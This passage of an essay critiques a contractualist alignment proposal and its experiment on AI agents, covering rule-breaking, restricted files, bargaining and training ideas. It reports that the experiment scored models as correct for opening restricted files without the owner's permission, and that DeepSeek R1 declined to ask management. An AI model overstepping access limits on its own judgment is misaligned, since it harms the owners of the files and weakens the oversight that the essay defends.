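With the last prompt, the models tended to apply rules in the easy cases and simulated bargaining more often in the hard ones. This prompt helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most. The larger models had less to gain, and the same may be true of newer models.

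Token counts are an imperfect measure of computation. All four models can reason before they write an answer, so a one-word answer doesn't necessarily mean that a model used little computation. Levine and colleagues chart reasoning tokens separately in an appendix and acknowledge that a direct measure would be better. They also say that more work is needed to confirm that the extra computation made the answers more accurate.

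### What the correct answers assume

The results depend heavily on the prompts. For the rules prompt, Levine and colleagues told the models that their job was to make sure nobody violates a rule. A model that follows this instruction will answer "no" in nearly every hard case, which the researchers count as wrong. For the bargaining prompt, they told the models to treat whatever the bargainers decide as the moral answer and to set aside any other ideas about morality. High accuracy with this prompt therefore shows that models can recognize a mutually beneficial option when told to look for one, but not that choosing it is right.

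The scores also aren't evidence for agreement over total welfare as the standard. In the hard cases the benefit is large and the harm is small, and in the easy cases the reverse is true, so a model that only added up benefits and harms would get every case right. To tell the two standards apart, the researchers would need stories in which breaking a rule produces a large total benefit but leaves the person the rule protects worse off.

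The hard stories about Hank are close to such cases. The stranger promises the money to Hank alone, to use however he likes, and the stories don't mention sharing it. If Hank keeps it all, his neighbor comes home to plastic forks in the lawn and gets nothing in return. Someone who adds up welfare can still answer "yes", because Hank gains far more than the neighbor loses, but a contractualist can do so only by assuming that Hank will pay his neighbor. The bargaining prompt includes a request for creative solutions, which encourages a model to consider such a payment, but the minimal prompt doesn't.

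Many people would also reject the official answers. Most participants in the main blue-house experiment rejected every case they saw, although many of them saw offers far below $1 million. Because the proposal is normative, Levine and colleagues don't have to defer to the majority, but they do need to argue that the majority is wrong rather than just label "yes" as correct.

The experiment is also a limited test of how well a model chooses a method. The prompt instructs a model to bargain even in some of the easy cases, because they are unusual and breaking the rule could expose very sensitive data or badly damage someone's career. These cases are easy because the harm is much greater than the benefit, but a model has to compare the two to notice this, and that comparison is already a large part of bargaining. Cases with both a large benefit and a large harm would better test whether a model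 can tell when further thought is worthwhile.

The 240 AI-agent stories also probably come from only about 40 basic situations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the four models in the experiment, helped to write the stories by turning hard ones into easy ones and easy ones into hard ones, then making three slightly different versions of each. Levine and colleagues call for a wider range of cases that better represent what AI agents encounter.

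### Restricted files and absent owners

In some of the hard stories, an AI assistant needs information from a restricted file that it isn't supposed to open, but the owner is away and can't be reached. Levine and colleagues count opening the file as correct, reasoning that the owner would consent to a small intrusion that helps everyone.

This answer has some merit. A good human assistant might open the file, and the owner might be upset to learn that a major project had failed over one harmless document. Strict rule-following also has drawbacks, as when models wouldn't spend an extra cent on flour.

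But the stories give the assistant information it wouldn't normally have. In one of them, the assistant already knows that the material is purely work-related and not sensitive, and that the owner wants the project to succeed. A real assistant might have to open the file to learn what was in it, and by then it would be too late to respect the owner's wishes.

Mistakes about consent also matter more when few owners would consent. Suppose an assistant finds 1,000 useful restricted files, and the owners of 20 would let it open them. If it judges consent correctly 95% of the time, it will open 19 of those 20 files, but it will also open 49 of the other 980. Nearly three-quarters of the files it opens will belong to people who would have refused. This problem would be easy to miss in a test where half the owners would consent, because only about one in 20 of the files opened would be a mistake.

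The mistakes might also be biased. An assistant working for the person who wants the file could favor that person as much as people favor themselves when they imagine a negotiation. In one of the published stories, a successful grant would bring $1 million to the user's research group, with no stated benefit to the file's owner. A model could easily mistake a benefit to the user's group for a benefit to everyone.

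An AI model's decision also affects more than one case. The bargaining prompt instructs the model to assume that its answer won't necessarily set a precedent, since the parties can renegotiate each new case. That might be reasonable for one human assistant, but thousands of copies of a model may face similar choices and will tend to make them in the same way. Their decisions work more like a policy, so it makes more sense to ask what file owners would agree to as a general rule. Many owners would probably want restrictions that hold even when an assistant is confident that the owner would make an exception. RRC can therefore support a strict rule about access, even if bargaining over a single file would favor opening it.

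Access limits also let people control an AI system without having to trust its judgment. If an assistant sometimes opens restricted files for good reasons, an administrator reading the logs can't easily tell a justified exception from a malfunction or an attack. An attacker could also exploit this flexibility by falsely claiming that a deadline is urgent and that the files' owner would approve.

The models in the experiment could answer only "yes" or "no", so they could not choose the sensible alternative of asking someone with the authority to decide. In one published example, DeepSeek R1 considered going to higher management but rejected the idea because of the delay and uncertainty. RRC allows this option, and Levine and colleagues describe when to involve people as a central question for the approach. Researchers could add "ask first" as a third answer and vary how long a reply would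 take. A good assistant should usually wait an hour rather than open private files without permission, and it should need a very strong reason to go ahead when no reply is possible.

### Judgment within firm limits

AI companies face the same choice when they write general instructions for their models. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules in the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026, but it sets a few hard constraints that Claude must never violate, however convincing the argument for doing so. It also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight.

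OpenAI also combines judgment with firm limits. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), it dropped much of its detailed guidance on style and organized the rest around five values, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and a person's instructions are normally the best evidence of what they want. Models exercise this judgment within limits set by OpenAI and under human oversight.

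Anthropic puts more emphasis on the model's own values and OpenAI on what people intend, but neither asks its models to treat every rule as a stand-in for an agreement that the models may reconsider. An assistant that followed either company's document would have good reason to leave the restricted file closed and tell its user why.

Another difference is that in RRC, high stakes are a reason to think beyond the rules, while Anthropic considers firm rules most useful where mistakes would be severe or where flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model. High stakes favor the rule when the main danger is in departing from it, as with the drivers on the mountain road. For an AI model, departing from the rule is dangerous because the model might reason badly or someone might be deceiving it.

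*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* argues that giving AI systems a deontological morality doesn't guarantee that they will be safe, and that the difficulty of aligning them completely is only part of the problem. This is a useful warning against relying on moral rules alone, but it is less of an objection to access limits, because people can enforce those from outside the system regardless of its moral views.

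### Bargaining power and impartial deliberation

In the alignment proposal, Levine and colleagues require agreements to be mutually beneficial and free of deception, manipulation and coercion. These conditions protect the file's owner from an unwanted intrusion, but they offer less protection to people whose alternatives are bad.

Suppose an AI system sets the rent for an apartment. The landlord could get $1,400 a month from someone else, and the applicant would pay up to $2,000. The Nash bargaining solution is $1,700, which leaves each of them $300 better off. If the applicant then loses her only other option and would pay up to $2,600, the solution rises to $2,000. The apartment and the landlord's costs haven't changed, but she pays $300 more because she is desperate. A system that set rents for a whole city would raise the rent for every tenant in her position.

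Gabriel and Franklin, who helped write the alignment proposal, think their revised version of RRC, which centers on impartial deliberation, could identify principles for AI systems and help those systems reason efficiently about individual cases. In the rental example, impartial deliberation would mean looking for terms that landlords and tenants could both justify, without letting the applicant's desperation raise the price.

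Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle* (2025), had already argued that AI alignment should aim to treat people's claims fairly. They think following human intentions, or being helpful, honest and harmless, isn't enough, because these goals lack the right kind of justification and don't give adequate guidance to systems that deal with many parties in many areas of life.

This revision answers an important objection to the original proposal, but it makes agreements harder to calculate. A system can estimate what an applicant would pay, but people disagree about what a fair rent is. If people deliberated about the principles in advance, the system could apply them as rules instead of settling this question for every apartment. That would also fit RRC's emphasis on saving effort.

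### Training models to use these methods

Prompting is only a first step. Levine and colleagues suggest several ways to train models to use RRC, but they haven't tested any of them.

The simplest proposal is to collect examples of good reasoning by each method and train a model to reproduce them. This resembles Deliberative Alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written policies before it answers. The examples could come from philosophers and professional mediators, or from models given prompts like those in the experiment. If models supply the examples, training could also pass on the experiment's questionable assumptions, such as the idea that a decision about one file sets no precedent.

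Another suggestion is to have several AI systems debate a decision, each representing a person affected by the decision. A human committee would accept or reject each result, and developers would train a model on the accepted results or the reasoning behind them. This would give the absent owner an advocate. But the committee might approve a bargain that the owner would reject, so developers would still need to check some results with the people affected.

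A third approach has a language model translate a situation into a formal description of the rules and of what each person wants, and then uses a separate program to calculate the agreement. The hybrid method's success on the overfishing story provides some support for this approach. Levine and colleagues point out that a formal description allows a program to verify mutual benefit. But the program can verify only that the agreement follows from the description, so if the language model is wrong about what someone wants, the program will calculate the wrong agreement.

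The 2026 revision also suggests using reinforcement learning to teach a model when to think harder, by rewarding accuracy and penalizing computation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and simulating a negotiation loses 0.2 points. The model should then simulate a negotiation only if doing so makes a correct answer at least 20 percentage points more likely, whether a mistake would waste a minute or ruin someone's career. For the model to follow RRC, the reward would have to penalize serious mistakes more heavily than trivial ones.

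Models may also need to learn to bargain more realistically. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found that language models behave differently from people in standard economic games. GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded little to incentives, while o3-mini came closer to maximizing its own payoff. The team proposes fine-tuning models to correct this. The study didn't test RRC, but it suggests how simulated negotiations could go wrong. A model that cooperates too readily might also simulate file owners who consent too readily, while one that focuses on payoffs might simulate owners who would sell their privacy for a small bonus. Before training a model on such simulations, researchers could ask actual file owners what they would allow and compare their answers with the model's predictions.
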